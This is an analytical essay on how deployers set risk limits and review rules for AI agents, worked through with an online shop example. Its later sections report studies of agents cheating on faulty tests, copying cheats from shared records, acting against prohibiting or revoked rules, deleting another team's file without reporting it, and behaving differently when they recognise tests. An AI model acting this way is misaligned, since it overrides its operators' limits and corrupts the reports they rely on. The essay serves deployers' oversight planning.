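Some of what agents do has no human baseline. An employee who is careless with customers' addresses discloses them one at a time, whereas an agent with access to the whole customer database could disclose 50,000 in a minute. Comparing their mistakes per email would not account for the number of addresses disclosed.

French law provides for cases where no comparable system exists. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), a guide to automated road transport, explains that the designer can then establish the level of safety through a specific study of the new system. A deployer could do the same for an agent, but the study would only estimate the risk, and the deployer would still need another reason to accept that risk.

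Suppose the shop's agent starts writing a personal apology to every customer whose parcel is late, which no employee had time to do. Now and then it sends one customer's name and order to another. The employees made no such mistakes because they sent no apologies, so any mistake makes the agent worse than they were. Read literally, the rule would forbid the apologies however much customers liked them. The manager has to weigh the value of the apologies against the harm, or limit the harm by leaving names and orders out of the messages.

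## Whose attitude to risk an agent should follow, and how to learn it

Two shops could measure the same error rate for the same agent and still reasonably choose different refund limits. One owner might accept a small chance of a bad month in return for lower costs, while the other would rather pay for certainty. Every rule for setting a threshold relies on somebody's attitude to risk. The 85th percentile relies on drivers' attitudes, and the value of a statistical life relies on those of workers and survey respondents. Even Vision Zero relies on the attitudes of the researchers who decide which speeds count as safe. Whoever sets an agent's permissions has to decide whose attitude should count and find out what it is.

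### What people put up with and what they say

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer a whole society's attitude to risk from its accident records. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, the number of deaths people tolerate from an activity shows how many they find acceptable.

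*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes how Starr estimated the risk of death and the monetary benefit for several activities, some voluntary and some hard to avoid. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk from an activity that became twice as beneficial.

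Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Starr's line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. He had placed natural hazards arbitrarily, since they have no benefit to measure. Without that point, acceptable involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of the benefit, while acceptable voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them varied with the benefit.

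The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income depended on it, but Otway and Cohen used the industry's output and got only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

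Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they have some control over it and can avoid it. The online shop's owner chose to use an agent, but the woman whose address the agent gave to a stranger had only received a present, so nothing she did reveals how much risk she would accept. Starr's method treats a risk as acceptable if society has not reduced it, but people may leave a risk alone because they don't know about it or can't reduce it.

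In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how acceptable they found the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, and members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the design in *What makes risk acceptable*, and repeated it in 2013 with 75 people recruited online across the United States. Some participants scored each activity or technology for its risk of death, and others for its benefit to society. Everyone then judged whether its present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by how many times it should change. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth its cost.

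| Judgement of the present risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 8% |

If society had already found an acceptable balance for each activity, as Starr assumed, most answers in 1978 should have been "acceptable". The 2013 answers fit his view better. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this may be mainly because many of the activities had become safer. They also note that the Oregon group was liberal and environmentally minded, so it may have had stricter standards than the later participants.

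Some of the answers are hard to interpret. In 2013, participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items but on average wanted them hardly any safer. They wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. The averages may hide strong disagreement, because a person who would allow ten times the risk cancels out one who would allow only a tenth of it.

People's demands for safety may also be unreliable. *Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers and to the risks of new technologies, but does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet. It adds that precautions tend to become extravagant when the people at risk don't share the cost. A gift recipient pays nothing directly for the shop's email filter, so she has little reason to accept a cheaper one. The shop's owner has the opposite bias, because he pays for the filter and won't suffer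 if an address leaks.

### Copying the user or setting a standard

A developer can build an attitude to risk into an agent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report, gives the example of two people planning dinner. Both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another, but it takes no reservations, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table. One takes the chance, and the other books the restaurant they like less. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not tell which restaurant to choose for each person.

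Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an agent. It can be a proxy that acts in the user's name, such as an assistant that answers her email, and should then take the risks she would take. It can also be an off-the-shelf tool that exists to get a good result, in which case the developer decides how much risk it takes. Retirement funds work like such tools, in that experts design a few funds, show how each would have performed, and let savers choose. In one set of model portfolios for 1970 to 2014, the cautious one returned 8.1 percent a year with a maximum loss of 14 percent, while the aggressive one returned 10 percent a year with a maximum loss of 44.4 percent. A developer could likewise offer cautious and bold versions of an agent and list the error rates of each.

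The report also uses a distinction, which it takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, between views of how to take risks for somebody else:

| View | Attitude to follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential | The client's own, as far as possible | An assistant books the early flight because her employer hates to run late |
| Required | One that an outside standard fixes | Someone deciding for strangers takes the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable |
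| Permissive | Any reasonable attitude, including the adviser's own | A doctor declines to order every test that an anxious patient wants |

A proxy should be deferential, whereas a tool can follow either of the other views. The choice depends partly on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if she was cautious only to protect her money, but if she also minded having her savings gambled, the adviser did something she objected to, even though she is now richer.

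An agent should not always defer to its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not copy a person who likes to drive 30 mph over the speed limit. One of their design options is "deference with guardrails", in which the agent follows its user's attitude to risk only within a reasonable range.

The most important guardrails concern harm to other people. When the agent pays refunds, it can follow the shop owner's attitude to risk, because the money is his. But his willingness to take risks doesn't entitle him to endanger strangers, so when the agent handles addresses it should follow a stricter standard that he doesn't set. The same agent can therefore be a proxy when it pays refunds and a tool when it handles addresses.

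### Learning a user's attitude

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with lotteries. In a 2002 experiment described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10 percent chance of paying the higher prize, and this chance rose by 10 percentage points with each later choice.

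Someone who cares only about the average payout switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, where it pays 18 cents more on average. Someone who waits until the seventh gives up an average of 18 cents at the fifth choice and 51 cents at the sixth to reduce risk. Depending on the conditions, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse like this, 13 to 29 percent were neutral, and 6 to 15 percent sought risk. An agent that aims for the best average result would therefore take more risk than most people do.

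Holt and Laury also compared real payouts with imaginary ones. People took fewer risks when the money was real, and higher stakes made them more cautious only with real money. A developer who calibrated an agent with a questionnaire about imaginary choices would therefore tend to make it take more risks than its user would, especially when a lot is at stake. Other researchers have found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method of measurement.

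A developer could instead watch what users do. An investment agent might study its user's past trades, which are real choices of the kind it will make for her. But the record may not show which alternatives she considered or whether she was happy with the result. The developer could also ask her about past decisions, although people forget details and like to present themselves well.

Asking people one general question about risk works better than these problems would suggest. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, how willing people said they were to take risks in general predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Their attitudes differed between areas of life such as driving, health and money, but a single underlying trait explained about 60 percent of the variation.

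Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries. They suggest asking users the general question on a scale from 0 to 10, sorting them into five classes, and then adjusting the agent to each user's behavior in different areas of life. A travel agent built this way might get users who answer 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, those in the middle three hours before, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. Five classes are a crude division, but there is hardly enough evidence to support a finer one.

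Watching how people use an agent also doesn't show whether their choices reflect their attitude to risk or their beliefs about the agent's reliability. A user who lets an agent act alone may enjoy risk, or she may be cautious and believe the agent rarely makes mistakes. Holt and Laury's experiment avoided this problem because everyone knew the odds, so differences in choices came mainly from differences in attitude.

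### What users of a coding agent choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, chose full auto-approval, where the agent never has to stop for permission, in roughly 20 percent of sessions. People with about 750 sessions chose it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

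Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 8,000 of these (0.8 percent) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and couldn't always tell a real one from a test. The Claude Code sessions were a separate sample, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to them.

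Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. That would be a reasonable preference. The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew smoothly, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, rather than jumping when new models came out. This suggests that users' growing trust played a part.

The reasons for the interruptions weaken this as evidence of caution. In a sample of 500,000, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). None of the common reasons was specifically about danger. Experienced users may also be doing harder work that needs more guidance, and people who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

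Habit is another possible explanation. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. People have to write the rules themselves, so the default setting can't explain them directly. But they may write them to get rid of the prompts rather than because they have weighed the risk. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

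Defaults probably matter too. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from users discovering that they could turn it on. When auto mode became the default in August, users on individual or team plans who had never opened the settings went from seeing many prompts to seeing few, though their attitude to risk hadn't changed.

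A user's settings may even give the wrong impression of the risk she runs. The automatic check stopped many more dangerous commands than the testers did, so a cautious user who reviews everything herself could be at greater risk than a relaxed one who leaves the check on.

A developer could test these explanations by randomly assigning new users different starting settings. If most users had moved to similar settings after six months, they would probably be following a preference. If most had kept the settings they started with, the default would be determining their choice. The developer could detect habit by comparing how often people refuse trivial requests and serious ones. Someone who refuses both equally rarely is probably not weighing the risk.

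### One bet or a hundred

Even a developer who knew each user's attitude to risk exactly might have a reason not to follow it. Suppose an agent can take a bet for its user with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. She would gain $50 on average, but a cautious user may reasonably refuse the bet because losing $100 would bother her more than winning $200 would please her.

Now suppose the developer has to decide whether agents should take 100 independent bets of this kind. Together the bets gain $5,000 on average. They lose money overall only if 33 or fewer win, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. A developer who looked at all 100 together would accept them.

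An agent can stand in for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as its user, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a developer or regulator. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the choice between the two the "moral proxy problem". The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar bet in 1963, but Thoma's examples involve lives.

In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car comes up behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing the two people in the other car. Thoma thinks many drivers, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in the lane would kill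 about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

If developers copy cautious users' attitude to risk, more people will almost certainly die overall. But if developers look only at the totals, they impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people disagree, and users have to live with decisions they wouldn't have made. Thoma argues that a developer can't avoid the choice by saying that it shares responsibility with users, because the developer's point of view and the user's call for different designs.

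The case for looking at totals depends on the bets being independent, as Thoma assumes in her examples. But copies of one model can fail together. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model has a flaw that makes it lose every bet, and that without the flaw it wins each bet with a chance of 5 in 9. Overall, the chance of winning any single bet is still even, and the average gain from 100 bets is still $5,000. But the chance of an overall loss is now about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 2,300, and a flawed model would lose $10,000. With 10,000 bets, the chance of an overall loss would still be about 1 in 10, and a flawed model would lose $1 million.

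A developer who sees all the bets may then have more reason for caution than a user who sees only one. The user risks $100 either way, but the developer has to consider the chance that every user loses at once.

If 100 users take one bet each, about 50 of them lose $100, which the total also doesn't show. The shop is in a better position because it makes all 20,000 refund decisions itself, so its savings offset its losses. Even a cautious owner has little reason to worry about a single $30 mistake, as long as the $2,500 in the refund account caps the loss from a flaw shared across decisions.

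### Asking everyone else

Users and developers both expect to gain from an agent, but the pedestrian in Thoma's example is neither. Most third parties have never made a choice about agents that would reveal how much risk they accept, so the obvious way to find out is to ask the public.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do or bring about within ten years, in areas from driving to warfare. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. People thought many of them likely but often saw high risks and limited benefits. Perceived benefits influenced the overall ratings somewhat more than perceived risks (standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50). People may therefore accept a fairly risky agent if they can see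 how it benefits them, but third parties often get little or no benefit.

These ratings can't be used to set a threshold, because the survey had no question about how many accidents would be acceptable. The American answers from 2013 come closer. On average, participants wanted motor vehicles to be about five times safer if they had rated benefits first, and about eight times safer if they had rated risks first. People were driving almost all of those vehicles, so an automated car that was only as safe as human drivers would still carry a risk that these participants found too high.

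Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, which makes them almost seven times safer by that measure. That falls within the range the participants wanted, although they were judging the risk of death. The answers of 75 people are weak evidence for a national standard, but they suggest that the public may want machines to be safer than people.

A more useful survey would show people the alternatives and the drawbacks of each. The shop's manager could ask customers to choose between two ways of helping someone who has forgotten where they sent a gift. The agent could email them the address, with an estimated one address in 10,000 going to the wrong person, or the shop could require everyone to log in to look it up. Most customers both send and receive parcels, so they would weigh the inconvenience of logging in against a danger to themselves.

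The choice would still be hypothetical, and a large majority might prefer the emails, outvoting a woman who is hiding from a violent former husband. The manager could instead add a setting to each customer's account that hides their address from the agent. Customers would then make a real choice, and the woman could protect herself without persuading anyone else.

Most customers will never open that setting, so the default will apply to them, as it will to people who have no account because someone else ordered their present. The manager doesn't know how much risk any of these people would accept, but the default should be to hide the address, because exposing it wrongly could get someone killed, while hiding it needlessly only means that somebody has to log in.

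## Turning a tolerated risk into limits on an agent's actions

Owners and managers usually think about harm per year, but an agent's settings apply to single actions, such as paying a refund or changing a price. To get from one to the other, a deployer can list the harms the agent could cause, set a yearly limit for each, and divide each limit by the number of actions it expects the agent to take in a year. It then decides which actions the agent may take alone, which need a review and which to forbid.

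### From a yearly limit to a limit per action

The online shop has limits of 300 wrong refunds a year and one disclosed home address in ten years. The agent has also started updating prices on the shop's website, where a misplaced decimal point could cost $50,000 before anyone noticed. The owner would accept one mistake like that in ten years.

| Harm | Limit per year | Actions per year | Limit per action |
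|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund of up to $50 | 300 | 20,000 refunds | 1 in 67 |
| Badly wrong price | 0.1 | 5,000 price changes | 1 in 50,000 |
| Address sent to the wrong person | 0.1 | 50,000 emails | 1 in 500,000 |

The limit per action has to change with the volume of work. If the agent sends twice as many emails next year, the limit for each email tightens to 1 in a million. An address could also leak through a delivery notice or a shared file. The combined risk from all these routes has to stay within one disclosure in ten years, just as the combined risk from Concorde's hundred catastrophic failure conditions had to stay within one allowance.

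The manager then compares each limit with her estimate of how often the agent makes that mistake. The agent gets 1 refund in 100 wrong, which is within the limit, so it may pay refunds of up to $50 on its own. In tests it got about 1 price in 10,000 badly wrong, which is five times the limit, so price changes need a review. She has no usable estimate for addresses, so she forbids the agent to put them in emails.

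The order in which software applies these rules matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that checks the forbidden list first, then the allowed list, and sends everything else, including actions nobody thought of, to a person. The design classifies actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while ones that are too fine are a burden to maintain.

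People may also write worse rules than they realise. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own rules for an agent with people who approved its actions as it worked. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach, meaning actions that went beyond the task. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. The shop's manager can reduce this danger by testing her rules on last year's log and reading what they would have allowed.

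An agent can still do what it has been told not to do. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether agents would act on instructions that someone had since withdrawn. When a rule in the prompt explicitly prohibited the action, agents still took it in 12.9 percent of trials. Most of these cases involved deleting backups, under a rule that allowed an exception with written approval. In the other four scenarios, the rate was 4.6 percent. A ban on sending addresses by email is therefore safer if the agent never sees them, for example because a separate program prints the delivery labels.

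### When a review is worth its cost

The manager's test for refunds applies to other actions too. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the share of harmful actions a reviewer stops and *c* the cost of a review. A review cuts the expected loss from *p* × *L* to (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*, so it pays when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

For the shop's price changes, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *L* is $50,000, so each unreviewed change costs an average of $5. An employee who earns $30 an hour and spends a minute on each review costs $0.50. If reviewers did as well with prices as Anthropic's testers and automatic check did with dangerous commands, the results would be:

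| Reviewer | *q* | Benefit per review | Cost | Badly wrong prices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.136 | $0.68 | $0.50 | One every 2.3 years |
| Automatic check | 0.89 | $4.45 | $0.50 | One every 18 years |

Both reviews are worth their cost, but only the automatic check keeps the rate of badly wrong prices below the owner's limit of one in ten years. The manager needs to compare a review's cost with its benefit, and separately check whether the remaining risk is within the limit.

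The human review breaks even if the reviewer stops 10 percent of harmful actions, but the rate for Anthropic's testers fell to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. At that rate, each review costs 50 cents and saves 25. Having a person review what the automatic check has already allowed would be an even worse use of money. In the experiment, people caught only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that way, which would save about 3 cents per price change.

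A better prompt can make human review more useful. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt, and 29 of 120 with a prompt that gave more information and organised it around the action's consequences. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the effect of the layout was too small to distinguish from chance. Stopping 76 percent of unsafe requests instead of 45 percent would raise the shop's benefit from $2.25 to $3.79 per review.

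People also refused more harmless requests, 14 percent instead of 8. With the shop's figures, the longer prompt would still be better unless each wrong refusal cost more than about $26 or the extra reading took several minutes. But real reviewers would probably do worse than these participants, who had good reason to look for trouble because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. An employee at the shop would see only one badly wrong price in 10,000.

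### Losses too large to average

The review rule uses an average loss, which a few very large losses can dominate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public reports from people whose AI agents misbehaved. Of 3,607 reports, a language model classified 41 percent as negligible, 38 percent as minor, 17 percent as significant and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures.

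Suppose these shares were right for a company, and that a negligible incident cost it nothing, a minor one $100, a significant one $5,000 and a severe one $200,000. Severe incidents would account for 88 percent of its losses. If the company had recorded thirty incidents, there would be about a 36 percent chance that none of them was severe. In that case, it would estimate its average loss at about an eighth of the true figure and skip reviews that were well worth their cost.

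Even a correct average is a poor guide when one loss could end the business. Suppose the shop's agent also places 5,000 orders a year with suppliers, and 1 order in a million is a mistake so large that it costs $400,000 and forces the shop to close. The expected loss is 40 cents an order. By the review rule, a 50-cent review isn't worth it even if it catches every such mistake, so the owner skips it and gains an average of $500 a year. He also accepts an almost 1 in 10 chance of losing the shop within twenty years. Averaging offsets that loss with the savings from good years, but a shop that has closed can't earn the money back.

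Harm to many people at once raises a similar problem. A leak of 50,000 addresses once in 50,000 years exposes as many people on average as a leak of one address every year. But the shop could phone one woman the same day and help her move, which neither it nor the police could do for 50,000 people. The rule also counts only the losses that someone includes in *L*, and the shop has less reason to include other people's losses.

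A deployer should therefore guard against the largest losses before it calculates whether reviews are worthwhile. It can forbid an action or, as in Vision Zero, limit how much harm a mistake can do. The owner could ask his suppliers to refuse any order above $5,000 unless he confirms it by phone. The agent could have a tool that opens one customer's record at a time instead of access to the whole database.

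A cap can also make reviews unnecessary. If the website rejects any price more than 20 percent below the old one, a wrong price might cost $2,000 instead of $50,000. The expected loss falls to 20 cents a change, which is less than the 50 cents a review costs. An employee then has to enter the prices for a half-price sale by hand, but that takes much less time than checking 5,000 changes a year.

### Error budgets

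Software companies already manage small failures with yearly, quarterly or daily allowances. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping large online services running, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims to answer 99.99 percent of them successfully, so it can fail 250 a day and still meet its target. Engineers call this allowance an error budget. New software causes failures, but engineers can release features quickly while some of the budget is left. When they have used it up, they usually stop releasing features until the service is reliable again.

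Google treats a service's reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. Each further improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the last, and users often can't notice it because their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. Exceeding the target by a wide margin may therefore waste money or delay new features. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google set a lower target for it than for its business products because YouTube was still changing fast.

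The shop's limit of 300 wrong refunds a year gives it a budget of 25 a month, of which the agent uses about 17. The manager could use the rest for an experiment, such as letting the agent pay regular customers up to $80. If the month's budget ran out on the 20th, employees would check every refund for the rest of the month. The manager and the owner would agree on this rule beforehand. Google recommends such budgets partly because the balance between speed and reliability otherwise tends to depend on which team negotiates better.

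The shop's errors would be harder to count than Google's. A web server records its own failed requests, but a wrong refund looks like a correct one until somebody checks the order. If an employee checks 200 random refunds a month, she should find about two wrong ones at the agent's present error rate and three at the limit. She can't reliably tell those rates apart in a single month, but it's much easier over a year, when the expected numbers are 24 and 36.

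Some errors should not have a budget. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The second fault could justify shutting down the whole service while engineers fix it, even if the number of errors is the same. Likewise, the shop should not treat its limit of one address disclosure in ten years as an allowance. The British ALARP duty would require a cheap precaution that lowered the risk further, whereas an error budget would not. Budgets suit harms like the $30 refunds, where the shop both pays for the mistakes and gains from the extra speed.

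### How many clean trials are enough?

A limit is useful only if the deployer can check whether the agent meets it. If the agent's true rate of harmful actions is *p*, the chance that *n* independent actions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So, by what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent that completes *n* actions without harm has, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below 3/*n*.

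To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions are harmful, a deployer needs about 30,000 harmless actions in a row. If one action is harmful, the deployer needs about 47,000 in total. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether agents ask before acting, found that a model acted without the approval its instructions required in 2 of 600 cases. That is 1 in 300, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 95.

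Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made the same calculation for automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars caused fewer, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

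The shop would have to wait even longer if it relied on its own record. To confirm that a harm happens less than once in ten years, it needs thirty years without one. The number of actions doesn't change the wait, because a busier shop collects trials faster but needs a stricter limit on the risk of each action.

Simulated work is faster. The manager could have the agent make 150,000 price changes on a copy of the website, enough to test the limit of 1 in 50,000. A simple program could compare each new price with the one she wanted, so nobody would have to read them all. This works less well for emails, because a program may not have the facts about the customer needed to tell whether an address has gone to the wrong person.

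She could also test the agent and its automatic check separately. If the agent makes 3,000 price changes without a bad mistake, its rate of bad mistakes is probably below 1 in 1,000. If she then plants 300 bad prices among harmless ones and the check catches them all, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Together they should let through fewer than 1 bad price in 100,000 changes. Showing that directly would take 300,000 trials instead of 3,300. But the calculation assumes that the check catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as the planted ones, which may not be true if both run on the same model and misread the same supplier's price list.

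### Why a clean record can mislead

Thirty thousand trials with no observed harm show that the rate of harmful actions is below about 1 in 10,000 only if the reviewer would notice every harmful action. If the reviewer notices 89 percent of them, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 8,900. If the reviewer notices only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to about 1 in 1,360. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests of other models. It treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

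The person who runs the tests may also prefer a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. If the manager's bonus depends on how much work the agent does alone, somebody else should choose the trials and check the results.

**Failures that spread.** The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If the manager tests 30,000 emails that differ only in the customer's name, her test is closer to one trial than to 30,000. Agents that work together can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those that could see a teammate's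 cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. A deployer who tested these agents one at a time would expect about one agent in a team of sixteen to cheat, when as many as fifteen might.

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, mostly marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. The review rule assumes *p* is fixed, but here an action the reviewer had stopped still made later harmful actions more likely. Deployers could remove rejected work from the shared record or start a new agent for each task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on the next problem, but new agents given only those agents' notes cheated little more than others.

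The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. By the rule of three, this puts its rate of failing to report below about 1 in 28. That is a strong result compared with 94 percent, but far from 1 in 10,000.

The trials apply only to the model tested, so when the developer replaces it, the deployer has to start counting again, even if the new model is probably better. A shop that needs a year of real work to collect enough trials may never finish, since developers now release new models every few months. But the shop can keep simulated tests and run them again on each new model.

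An agent may behave well only on work that resembles the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find. The shop's agent might handle 30,000 ordinary complaints safely and then fail during a product recall, when the stock records are wrong and hundreds of angry customers write at once. The manager should test the agent separately under such conditions. Simple changes to the agents' working environment can help, though. In the same benchmark, they cut cheating by almost 88 percent without making the agents less successful.

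**Models that recognise tests.** A model that behaves more carefully when it thinks someone is testing it can pass any number of trials and still be dangerous in use. A model can also mistake real work for a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI's researchers weren't sure when "the agent understood it was taking real world action" in one of their tests. Running more trials doesn't help, because they all measure how the model behaves in tests. The manager can compare the error rate in her simulations with the rate in a random sample of the agent's real work. If the real rate is clearly higher, she shouldn't rely on the simulations.

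### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Few deployers can run tests on this scale for every model they might use, so published results are valuable. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent of runs. The highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

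The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, far more than chance could explain, and a gap this large should influence which model a deployer rents. Smaller gaps are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the difference between it and a model at 8.0 percent may be partly chance. The rates also change quickly between versions. The earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs.

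The shop's manager can't use 0.8 percent as the *p* in her review rule because it is a rate per run, and one run may contain many actions. If each run took fifty actions and each cheating run contained one cheat, the rate would be 1 in 6,250 actions. The 0.8 percent is also an average that gives equal weight to 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, and the shop's work may offer far more or far fewer opportunities to cheat.

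The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. Tampering with a score and deleting another team's file both count as cheating, but the losses could be very different. UK AISI has warned, as The Decoder reported, that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. In the review rule, *L* would then rise while *p* stayed the same.

The best model for one harm may not be the best for another. Gray Swan also tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting them. A shop whose agent reads email from strangers may care more about this risk than about cheating. The manager could use the tracker to choose two or three models that do well on the harms in her list, then run each through her simulated price changes and emails before deciding what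 it may do on its own.

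## Who bears the risk that remains

Even with good limits, an agent will do some harm, and the harm often falls on people who had no part in setting the limits. The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed a model that sorts the people involved in a risk into three roles: those who decide on it, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. One person can hold several roles. Someone who climbs a mountain alone holds all three, so her climb raises few questions of fairness.

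### A road and a shop

Officials set a road's speed limit, drivers choose how fast to go and save time by going faster, and pedestrians bear much of the danger. These roles overlap, because most adults who walk along the road also drive, and faster traffic brings their parcels sooner. A child who walks to school is exposed to the danger but benefits much less.

The shop's roles are further apart. The owner decides what the agent may do and keeps the savings, and customers get quicker replies. The woman who received a gift is only exposed. Hermansson and Hansson ask seven questions about the three roles, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply to nuclear power. Here they are for a pedestrian and for the woman:

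| Question | Pedestrian on a fast road | Woman whose address the agent could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| How much do exposed people benefit? | Somewhat, from deliveries and her own car trips | Hardly at all |
| Is the split of risk and benefit fair? | Doubtful, since drivers gain most of the time | Doubtful, since the shop keeps the savings |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | Yes, for example a footbridge | Yes, for example hiding her address |
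| How far do exposed people decide? | A little, through elections | Not at all |
| Do they have the relevant information? | Mostly, since she can see the traffic | No, she may not know the agent exists |
| Can some of them not be informed or included? | Young children | People whom customers mention in emails |
| Does the decision-maker gain from others' exposure? | Indirectly, if drivers reward officials with votes | Yes, directly |

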